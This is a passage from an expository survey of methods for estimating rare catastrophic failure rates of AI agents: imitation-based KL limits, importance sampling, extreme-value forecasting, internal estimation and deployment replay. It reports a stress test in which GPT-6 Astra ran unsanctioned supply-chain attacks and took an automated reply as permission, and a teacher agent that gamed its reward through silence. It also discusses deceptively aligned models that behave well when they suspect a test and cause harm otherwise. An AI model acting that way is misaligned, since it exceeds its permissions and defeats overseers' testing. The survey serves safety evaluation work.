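Human technicians can't write 1,000 plans for each ticket, so a developer might train a model to imitate their records and keep the agent close to that model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can be close to the imitation without being close to the people. Suppose the technicians never delete a production volume, but the imitation does so once in 1,000 tickets because its data can't rule out the action. The technicians' divergence from the imitation is only 0.001 nats, so it counts as a good imitation. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the technicians is infinite.

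Their main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred before. Its imitator is an ideal Bayesian that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, and more to those with shorter programs. For every hypothesis, there is another that agrees with it until some new event happens and then switches to maximising the agent's reward. Data from before the event fit both equally well, so the imitator gives the second a weight that depends only on how many extra bits it takes to describe the switch. If it takes 20 bits, the weight is about one in a million, and the agent can adopt the reward-maximising behaviour while diverging from the imitator by about 14 nats in total, however long the behaviour continues.

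More training data helps very little, because simple new events keep occurring. The result matters most if obtaining near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the agent does it by taking control of how its reward is measured. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for very capable agents.

In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a student's replies had positive sentiment. A second copy of the base model, Mixtral, played the student. The teacher could diverge from the base model by 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). It learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, and staying silent after that added little. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teaching better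 than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

A divergence of ten nats is enough to make certain a behaviour that the base model shows in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep answering students with silence in even that share of real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model's. With the same total budget, silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20. They conclude that developers should limit total divergence rather than divergence per token.

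The experiment shows that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, with only a small departure from the baseline. It doesn't test the theorem directly, because silence isn't a catastrophe and the theorem's ideal imitator can't be computed.

Cohen and colleagues also propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. With high probability, it is never more likely to take an action than the people it imitates, so a KL limit relative to it is at least as strict as one relative to them. Its action probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. Nobody has found a practical way to compute it, and even with a perfect version, KL limits would still be weak against harms that people cause rarely rather than never.

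### What the guarantees presuppose

All these bounds multiply or adjust the baseline's own harm rate, so the operator has to know that this rate is low. Estimating it from outcomes requires the large samples described in earlier sections. With q = 0.1, lowering the agent's limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 300,000 baseline tickets without a catastrophe, ten times as many as testing the agent directly. The method saves data only if those tickets already exist or the operator can reuse them for many agents. The guarantee doesn't cover harms that appear after the baseline's records end, because the baseline's rate doesn't include them.

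The operator also has to control the probabilities of actions. If both systems are language models, software can calculate the probabilities P(x) and B(x) that the agent and the baseline, respectively, would write a given plan x. The operator can carry out the agent's plan with probability min(1, 9B(x)/P(x)) and otherwise use a fresh plan from the baseline. This makes no plan more than ten times as likely as under the baseline, because the agent contributes at most 9B(x) and the baseline at most another B(x). If the baseline is a person, nobody can calculate B(x), but choosing among plans that the person wrote still works. Comparing outcomes can't replace this control, because an agent that makes one catastrophic action 1,000 times as likely, from one in a billion to one in a million, will have the same record as the baseline for hundreds of thousands of tickets.

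Finally, the baseline has to be safe in the situations that the agent creates. Its catastrophe rate of 1 in 100,000 comes from servers that technicians maintained. If the agent has spent months skipping backups, a deletion that would be safe on a well-kept server can destroy a customer's only copy. On the next ticket, the agent may make the same choice a technician would and still have a far higher chance than 1 in 100,000 of causing a catastrophe. The baseline's past outcomes don't show this risk because none came from servers in that state.

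## Experiments that search for failures and correct for the search

Plain sampling takes more than 1/p episodes to measure a harm rate of p, for the baseline as well as for the agent. *Importance sampling* can take far fewer. The overseer draws risky tasks more often than they occur in ordinary use, then gives each result a weight that undoes the oversampling. If a task x has probability P(x) in ordinary use and Q(x) in the test, and C is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the estimated harm rate after n episodes is

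p̂ = (1/n) Σ C·P(x)/Q(x).

Suppose 1% of server tickets involve production storage. The agent causes a catastrophe on 1 in 100 of these and never on any other ticket, so its overall rate is 1 in 10,000. The overseer runs 2,000 simulated tickets, half of them storage tickets. Each storage ticket has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other ticket has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. On average, ten storage tickets end in catastrophe, so the weighted estimate averages 10 × 0.02/2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

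The standard error is about 31% of that rate. Plain sampling would need 100,000 tickets for the same precision, and a plain sample of 2,000 would contain no catastrophe 82% of the time. But the overseer has to know P. If storage tickets actually make up 2% of the work, the true rate is twice the estimate.

### When the search looks in the wrong place

Now suppose storage tickets account for only half of the agent's risk. It causes a catastrophe on 1 in 200 of them and on about 1 in 20,000 of the others, so the overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. In 95% of tests like the one above, none of the 1,000 other tickets ends in catastrophe, and the estimate averages 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. In most of the remaining tests, a single catastrophe with a weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate. The average over all tests equals the true rate, but nearly all of the individual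 estimates are too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of such an estimate into two parts:

Var(p̂) = (p²/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of test episodes that contain the harm, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the distributions of harms in ordinary use and in the test. Oversampling storage tickets raises r from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 400, which cuts the first term from 10,000 to 395. But other tickets cause half of the catastrophes in ordinary use and only 1% of those in the test, so the second term is about 9,600. The total is therefore about 10,000, the same as without the search.

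A more lopsided test does worse than plain sampling. If only 1% of the test tickets were of the other kind, each would have a weight of 99, and the overseer would need 50 times as many tickets as with plain sampling. A common protection is the *defensive mixture*, which draws half of the tasks at their usual frequencies. No weight can then exceed 2, so the variance is at most about double that of plain sampling.

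The test's results do not show whether it has missed failures. Analysts usually check the effective sample size, calculated from the weights as (Σw)²/Σw². In 95% of the tests above, every observed catastrophe has the same weight of 0.02, so the effective sample size equals the number of observed catastrophes, which is the best possible value. Yang and colleagues point out that unobserved failures can make the true variance arbitrarily large while the effective sample size stays high.

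In a comparison of two systems, a search that suits one may miss the other's failures. Overseers usually know more about the baseline's failures and may design the search around them. Suppose storage tickets make up 1% of the tickets in actual use. The baseline causes catastrophes only on storage tickets, at a rate of 1 in 1,000, while the agent causes them on all tickets at a rate of 1 in 10,000. If overseers test each system on 10,000 storage tickets and 10,000 others, the baseline's corrected estimate should be near its true rate of 1 in 100,000. But there is a 37% chance that the agent causes no catastrophe on the 10,000 other tickets. Its estimate then averages 1 in a million, a tenth of the baseline's true rate, even though the agent is ten times more dangerous.

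### Predicting failures from weaker agents

Evaluators have to identify risky tasks before they can oversample them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this using the failures of weaker agents. In one of their two simulated tasks, an agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body from falling.

The typical fully trained humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to learn a pattern from. Versions from earlier in training fell much more often, so Uesato and colleagues used the training records to train a neural network that predicts the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting condition x (a track shape or a body position) and the stage of training.

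They searched for failures by drawing many starting conditions and running the agent on the one with the highest prediction. Estimating the failure rate required a sampling distribution Q. The variance of the estimate depends on Σ P(x)²f(x)/Q(x), which is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x), so they accepted each starting condition with a probability based on √f(x) and reweighted the results. When storage tickets account for only half of the server agent's risk, this rule assigns them 9% of the test, and the overseer still needs 60% as many tickets as with plain sampling. No choice of Q greatly reduces the number of tickets needed when half of the risk is spread thinly over ordinary work.

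| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are for 95% confidence. The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 in driving and 3,100 for the humanoid, but it reduced the number needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only 14 and 34. The gain was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, whereas a search ends at the first failure of any kind. Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that the predictor covered every kind. They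 could check that accuracy because they had also run 5 million plain episodes of driving and 20 million of the humanoid, which would be infeasible for most real systems.

Another experiment reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. It found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those conditions but still fell when started in others.

Uesato and colleagues' experiment on choosing between agents comes closest to a comparison with a baseline. They took 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. After 500,000 plain episodes, 36 of them had never failed, which left no basis for choosing among those 36. With the predictor, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they picked with plain sampling. But all 50 came from one training run, so their failures were probably related. A technician or another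 company's model has no weaker versions whose records would reveal the agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues also say that their approach isn't enough if the tested agent fails in entirely different ways.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an overseer can also search among its outputs. The overseer samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often. Each output is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Software can calculate both probabilities, so the overseer doesn't have to estimate how common an output is in ordinary use.

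Three papers from 2026 describe different ways to alter the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues shift the model's internal activations towards harmful answers (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). Yang and colleagues adjust its weights. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz reverse the change that safety training made (*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*).

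| | Models | Behaviour | Lowest rates checked | Outputs per estimate | Agreement with reference rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five small open models | Harmful answers, flattery, made-up facts | About 1 in 10,000 | 500 to 1,000 | Close for most queries |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | Chosen words, profanity | 1 in 1 billion | 128 (GPT-2) | Below 1 in 10 million, typically within a factor of 16 in 95% of repeats |
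| Reichherzer and colleagues | Versions of Qwen3-8B | Insecure code | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1,000 labelled, plus an unlabelled scan | 37 of 41 within a factor of 3 |

Angell and colleagues first measured the rates directly by sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. In small samples, Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B because it gave harmful answers to fewer requests, but this order reversed after 1,000 answers per request.

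Their importance-sampling estimates matched the brute-force rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the lowest brute-force rates are imprecise, because at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers contains only one harmful answer on average. They also left out requests for which brute force found no harmful answers.

Each estimate applies to one wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests, the estimated rate for one request to Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, although the meaning had barely changed. A comparison with an older model therefore needs a representative sample of the wordings people use, which a search over outputs doesn't provide.

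Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events by choosing ones whose rates they could verify. Most were the appearance of a particular word, or part of a word, anywhere in the text. They could get a precise reference rate for such an event from the model's next-token probabilities, even if the word never appeared. For events between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the altered model.

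Even an error of a factor of 16 is large when comparing two systems. If their estimates had independent errors of this size, roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the ratio between them could be off by a factor of 50 at the same confidence level, which would hide the tenfold gap between the server agent and its baseline. More samples reduce the error only if the altered model produces every important kind of failure.

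Searching for a deleted database is also harder than searching for a word. Yang and colleagues guide the search with a signal that rises before the failure happens, such as the probability of issuing a delete command. The signal can include harmless cases, which only waste samples, but if it leaves out a kind of failure, no later step in their method restores it.

### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

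Reichherzer and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, an open model, before and after fine-tuning it to write code that compares two secret tokens securely. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand outputs from each model usually contain no failures, so they can't show whether the fine-tuning helped. Settling the question by counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand outputs.

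Their alternative uses the difference d(u) between the log-probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model give to each possible next token u. They define a family of models by

log P_α(u) = log P_0(u) + α·d(u) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The original model is at α = 0, the fine-tuned model at α = −1, and a positive α pushes the original further away from the fine-tuned behaviour. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. Their token probabilities also show how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, because this slope equals the average derivative of log P_α over the failing outputs. A straight line from α = 4.5 back to 0 and −1 then gives estimates for both models from a single batch. The same outputs can be reweighted by importance sampling as a cross-check.

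Reweighting can still fail if the amplified model rarely writes the programs that cause the original failures, and straight-line extrapolation can fail if the true curve bends. In one task from a security benchmark, direct counts put the failure rate at 3.9 in 1,000 for an earlier version of the model and 1.2 in 10,000 for a later one, about a 32-fold improvement. The estimated improvement is 125-fold with extrapolation and about 3,300-fold with reweighting.

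None of the later version's known failing programs had appeared among the amplified failures. Reweighting therefore gave an estimate of about 1% of the true rate, and its 95% interval reached only 2% of that rate. Reichherzer and colleagues could identify the cause because they had the direct counts. An overseer who needs this method wouldn't have those counts, but a large gap between the two estimates from the same batch is at least a warning. Where the amplified failures included nearly all the known ones, reweighting was usually the more accurate of the two.

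### Choosing which steps to sample

An overseer comparing expected shortfall, the average of the worst results, can divide the test budget among the steps of a task. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, assume that the evaluator can restart a task at any step and sample what happens next. They use a small pilot to estimate how much the random variation at each step affects the expected shortfall, then allocate the budget in proportion to those estimates.

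Average results can't replace this calculation. In one of their examples, ten steps occur equally often and have rewards with the same mean and variance, but only one step can produce the outcomes that determine the worst 10%. The best allocation has one-tenth the mean squared error of an equal allocation. The reductions in error were smaller in practice. On CliffWalking, a grid on which an agent walks beside a cliff, the method's mean squared error was 76% lower than that of complete runs with the same number of steps. In a simulated workflow that reviews answers to financial questions in six model calls, complete runs had 2.4 to 3.4 times the error of a version of the method with extra protection.

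That version averages the calculated shares with shares based on how often each step occurs, in case the pilot misses a rare outcome and the calculated shares neglect the step that causes it. In large samples, the resulting error is at most twice the lowest achievable. The averaging offers little protection if both sets of shares neglect the same step. A comparison also needs a separate pilot for each system, because a step's influence depends on what the system does afterwards. For example, a bad backup matters more if the agent later deletes volumes without checking them.

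### Stress tests without the correction

A stress test also puts a model in situations likely to provoke a failure, but it reports the failure rate without reweighting it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, on 28 September 2026. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on, and in these simulations the attacked software was outside the scope of the assigned task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 did so in none.

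When failures are this common, a comparison needs few runs. If the true rates are 29.2% and 6.3%, about 40 independent runs per model give 80% power in a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

The 29.2% is the attack rate within this situation. The deployment rate also depends on how often users create the situation, which nobody knows. If it arose in 1 task in 1,000 and the model behaved the same way there, it would contribute about one attack per 3,400 tasks, or one per 3.4 million if it arose in 1 task in a million. Estimating the overall rate by importance sampling would require weighting by this frequency and also sampling all the other situations in which the model might attack.

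The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and it says the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The two older models never asked. A person who answered "no" might therefore have stopped some of Astra's attacks, but would not have had that chance with Sol's.

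Even the ranking may not carry over to deployment. OpenAI reports that in its own alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol overall to violate security and safety restrictions. This can be true alongside AISI's result. For example, if Astra violated restrictions on 0.05% of tasks outside the situations AISI tested, and Sol on 0.2% (both figures are invented), Astra would have the lower overall rate as long as the tested situations made up less than about 0.65% of its tasks.

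AISI considers information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing models, but says a full assessment must also find failures that no earlier model has shown, which it calls an urgent open problem. A stress test modelled on past incidents could miss such failures. Since 9 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has also cautioned that seeing no failures in its evaluations doesn't prove the model reliable in other settings.

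## Experiments that extrapolate from small samples to rare failures

Importance sampling makes failures happen during the test, but an overseer can instead measure how close ordinary episodes come to failing and extrapolate to harms rarer than any in the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) showed how to do this for language models.

A single run either ends in harm or doesn't, but the probability of harm can take any value between 0 and 1. Jones and colleagues define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that the model responds to it with a certain behaviour. For the server agent, a query is a ticket, and its elicitation probability is the fraction of runs that would end in catastrophe if the agent handled that ticket very many times. A test of 1,000 tickets can therefore show that the agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe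 on one of them, even if no catastrophe occurred.

### Fitting and extending the line

The method has five steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m queries.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. About i in every m + 1 queries score at least as high as the i-th highest.
4. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ, and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten points.
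5. Set S to 1/n and solve for ψ. This gives the score that one query in n exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

In terms of probabilities, the forecast Q(n) follows a power law:

−ln Q(n) = c·n^(−k), with k = −1/a and c = e^(b/a).

*Extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that falls exponentially, so ln S is a straight line in the tail. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel distribution by analogy with the training of language models, where −ln p for the correct text falls as a power of the computation used. Taking the riskiest of ever more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law, though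 the analogy doesn't prove that the line is straight.

### An illustration with a million tickets

As an invented example, suppose an overseer measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 tickets. The riskiest ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the tenth riskiest a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the scores of the ten riskiest tickets lie on a straight line. On a base-10 scale, −log p is 5 for the tenth ticket and 3 for the first. So −log p is multiplied by 0.6 when tickets become ten times rarer, and the forecast applies the same factor for each further tenfold step.

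| Tickets | −log₁₀ p of the riskiest | Chance of catastrophe on it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 63 |
| 100,000 | 1.08 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 million | 0.65 | 22% |

If the agent handles each of a million tickets once, extrapolating the same line gives about nine expected catastrophes. Averaging the 1,000 measured probabilities would give fewer than two. The extrapolated forecast is higher because 87% of the expected catastrophes come from tickets riskier than any in the sample, and the overseer can estimate their contribution only from the line.

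### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely Claude models were to give instructions for making them. For misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that adapt a model to a job, and gave the model two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000, or up to 500,000 when they reused queries.

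The simpler method in the comparison fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. Errors are averages measured in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
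| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts that cause one | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line was better than the normal curve throughout, but some of its errors were very large. Its forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, against 72% for the normal curve, so it erred toward caution more often.

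Most of these experiments used a shortcut that rarely works for agents. Jones and colleagues chose one fixed harmful text per substance, and software can calculate the probability of a fixed text in a single pass through the model. An agent's catastrophe can take many forms over many steps, so the overseer can't calculate its probability from one text. When Jones and colleagues counted any answer containing a key term, they had to sample 100 to 500 outputs per query. In the illustration, the tenth-riskiest ticket ends in catastrophe once in 100,000 runs, so measuring its probability by repetition would take several hundred thousand runs of that ticket alone. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using rare-event sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities. Without such a method, a forecast from 1,000 tickets can take more episodes than direct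 counting.

### A trigger that the sample lacks

Extrapolation assumes that the rarest failures lie on the same curve as the more common near-failures. Suppose that one ticket in 10,000 involves a mislabelled storage volume, and that the agent always deletes the wrong data when it meets one. On all other tickets it behaves as in the illustration. A sample of 1,000 tickets has a 90% chance of containing no mislabelled volume. When it contains none, the line still predicts nine catastrophes in a million tickets, but the true number is about 109.

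A better curve wouldn't help detect a trigger that is missing from the sample. If a trigger occurs on a share q of tickets, the earlier bound for clean records implies that the false-alarm and miss rates of any test for it add up to at least (1 − q)^m after m different tickets. This holds even if the overseer knows every elicitation probability in the sample exactly, because a sample without the trigger contains no evidence of it.

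Forecasts have also failed on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used a sample of toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to forecast the highest probability in a larger set that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts as the sample.

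They split the error of such forecasts into three main parts:

- Chance affects which scores come out highest. With ten points, this part tends to make forecasts too high, because the top scores are on average rarer than the positions that step 3 gives them, which makes the line too steep.
- The true tail may be curved. If risk rises faster with rarity than the line does, the forecast is too low, and if it rises more slowly, the forecast is too high.
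- The sample may lack a rare, dangerous kind of input. This makes the forecast too low, and the sample gives no warning of it.

Angell and colleagues also applied extreme value theory to their importance-sampling estimates to forecast how risky the riskiest wording of a harmful request would be. They had 25 wordings of each of 309 requests, and randomly assigned 30% of the wordings to the sample and 70% to the set they were forecasting. Nearly every request had wordings in both sets, so the experiment tested forecasts for new wordings but not for new kinds of request.

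### Training a model to fit the line

To make forecasts more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model instead of changing the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large pool of tasks at random into a small sample and a larger set that represents deployment. They fit the forecasting line to the sample, measure how far its predictions are from the highest scores in the larger set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. A second term in the training objective preserves the model's normal behaviour.

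A model could also become predictable by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against this and kept the split fixed, the squared error on new tasks fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore applies only adjustments that would lower a task's risk score.

In one experiment, a small language model played a game where it had to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. About 1 prompt in 300 was an especially strong attack, so a sample of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. In the other experiment, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal, and about 1 layout in 670 was full of traps.

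| | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Squared forecast error, after forecast training | about 60 times smaller | 14 times smaller |
| Squared forecast error, after ordinary training to reduce risk | less than 6 times smaller | 15 times smaller |
| Worst risk on new tasks, after forecast training | about 40 orders of magnitude lower | 3.5 times lower |

Forecast training did not reduce performance in the grid, where the average return rose by 27%, compared with 18% under ordinary training. In the password game, forecast training changed the model's replies to ordinary prompts less than ordinary risk training did. The change was more than a hundred times smaller at the first token the model generated, and about half as large at the first token of a reply without prior reasoning.

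On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the model's replies, as did ordinary risk training. A gentler version kept the replies normal, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and gave better forecasts in 33 of 40 sets of new prompts.

These gains depend on the training data, which include the strong attacks and the trap layouts, so the new tasks contain other examples of the same dangers. A mislabelled volume that never appeared in training would still be missing from both the sample and the forecast. The largest model had 8 billion parameters. The method needs risk scores for deployment-sized sets during training, so it is useful mainly when a developer will make many later forecasts from small samples. Training against a risk score can also make a model fail in ways the score doesn't measure, such as leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked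 for this in 8,064 longer replies per model and found that the original model leaked the password in 388 and the trained model in none.

### Estimating risk from a model's internals

Even if a failure never appears in the sample, its cause may be visible inside the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed in 2024 calculating the probability of a catastrophe from a network's internal workings, without first finding an input that causes one. Suppose a program flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and each respect depends on an internal feature that is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

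The main target is a *deceptively aligned* model, which behaves well when it suspects a test and causes harm when it sees a real opportunity. Even a model that is very good at telling the two apart will sometimes be wrong, so on a tiny share of test inputs it will mistake the test for a real opportunity and act. A benign model never decides to cause a catastrophe, and a catastrophic action is usually too complicated to happen by accident. The deceptive model's probability of catastrophe in testing should therefore be so much higher than the benign model's that a rough estimate would be enough to tell them apart, even if both probabilities are too small to measure by sampling.

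However, the estimate has to capture how the features depend on each other. If a single internal judgement that the opportunity is real switches on all 20 features, the probability of catastrophe is the probability of that judgement, and multiplying 20 small probabilities gives a far lower number. The Alignment Research Center gives a simpler example of the same error. A network computes a complicated yes-or-no function twice and checks whether the results agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time treats the two results as independent coin flips and puts the chance of agreement at 50%.

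The argument about deception also has exceptions. A deceptive model may be able to find harmful actions that the flagging program can never recognise. It may cause harm only on one input that testers can't produce, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. And if benign models set off false alarms more often than deceptive ones make mistakes, testers can't tell the two apart.

In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could feed it news articles with false dates, but it might detect that other details don't fit. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers can't know, such as the president's name, so that at least a few combinations would pass all of the model's checks. The internal method would then estimate how often this happens. Testers wouldn't need to find a passing input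 themselves, as long as the distribution contained one.

The first experiments, in Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), used small transformers with one, two and four layers and random strings of tokens as inputs. The rare event was the model ranking a chosen token first, which happened with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton used about 4 billion runs to find the true rates, and limited each estimation method to about 65,000.

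Wu and Hilton's better internal method splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines every first part with every second. This turns 65,000 runs into about 4 billion artificial ones. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. Their other internal method, fitting a normal curve, was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Wu and Hilton kept working on internal methods because a search for inputs that produce the rare output can fail completely. For example, nobody can find an input to a good cryptographic hash function that gives a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the function as random.

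The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes how the group reorganised its research in 2025 around beating random sampling. The group's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that did so in 2026 on simple networks with random weights. The method calculates a network's average output from its weights without running it, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needs for the same accuracy. With computation equivalent to N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities as low as 1/(100N) to within 30%.

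Random networks have no learned behaviour, deceptive or otherwise, and the method doesn't yet work on trained ones. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the group still lacks tools for identifying the structure that training adds and has spent little time on realistic inputs. The proposal therefore can't yet help anyone choose between an agent and a baseline.

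### Comparing two forecasts

An overseer could compare an agent with its baseline by measuring both on the same sample of tickets, fitting a line to each set of measurements and comparing the forecasts for the planned number of tickets. Even if the agent's riskiest ticket in the sample is safer than the baseline's, the agent may have the higher forecast for a million tickets if its risk rises faster as tickets get rarer.

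No published experiment appears to compare an agent with a trusted baseline in this way. In the closest one, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack queries. The more expensive model wrote better attacks, but the same budget bought 10 to 100 times as many from the cheaper one. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries per model identified the model with the riskier best attack in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the true probabilities for the two best attacks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

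The server agent's harm rate differs from its baseline's by only one order of magnitude. Suppose each forecast has an average error of 0.76 orders, the best figure for misuse in the earlier table, and the errors are independent, unbiased and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts would rank the two systems correctly 77% of the time. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the power to detect the tenfold difference would be about 18%. Halving both errors would raise the power to 44%. Using the same tickets for both systems may cancel some of the error, but nobody has measured how much.

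The method also needs a baseline that can attempt the same ticket many times under identical conditions. A human technician would remember the ticket after the first attempt, so the overseer can only compare the agent's forecast with a count of technicians' past catastrophes.

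## Replaying user traffic to compare a new model with its predecessor

The baseline for a new chatbot is usually the model it replaces, whose past conversations show what users ask. *Deployment simulation* replays those conversations with the new model and counts how often it misbehaves, so nobody has to invent test tasks or extrapolate from near-failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026.

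1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the deployed model and remove information that identifies users.
2. Cut off the deployed model's last reply in each one.
3. Let the new model, the candidate, write that reply instead.
4. Have a language model grade the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search them for unknown kinds.
5. Use the share of bad replies as a forecast of the candidate's rate in real use.
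6. After release, grade a sample of the candidate's real replies in the same way and compare.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. They made the final forecasts after the release but before looking at the real results.

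Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. The figure was almost 100% for conventional test sets.

### What 700,000 conversations can rule out

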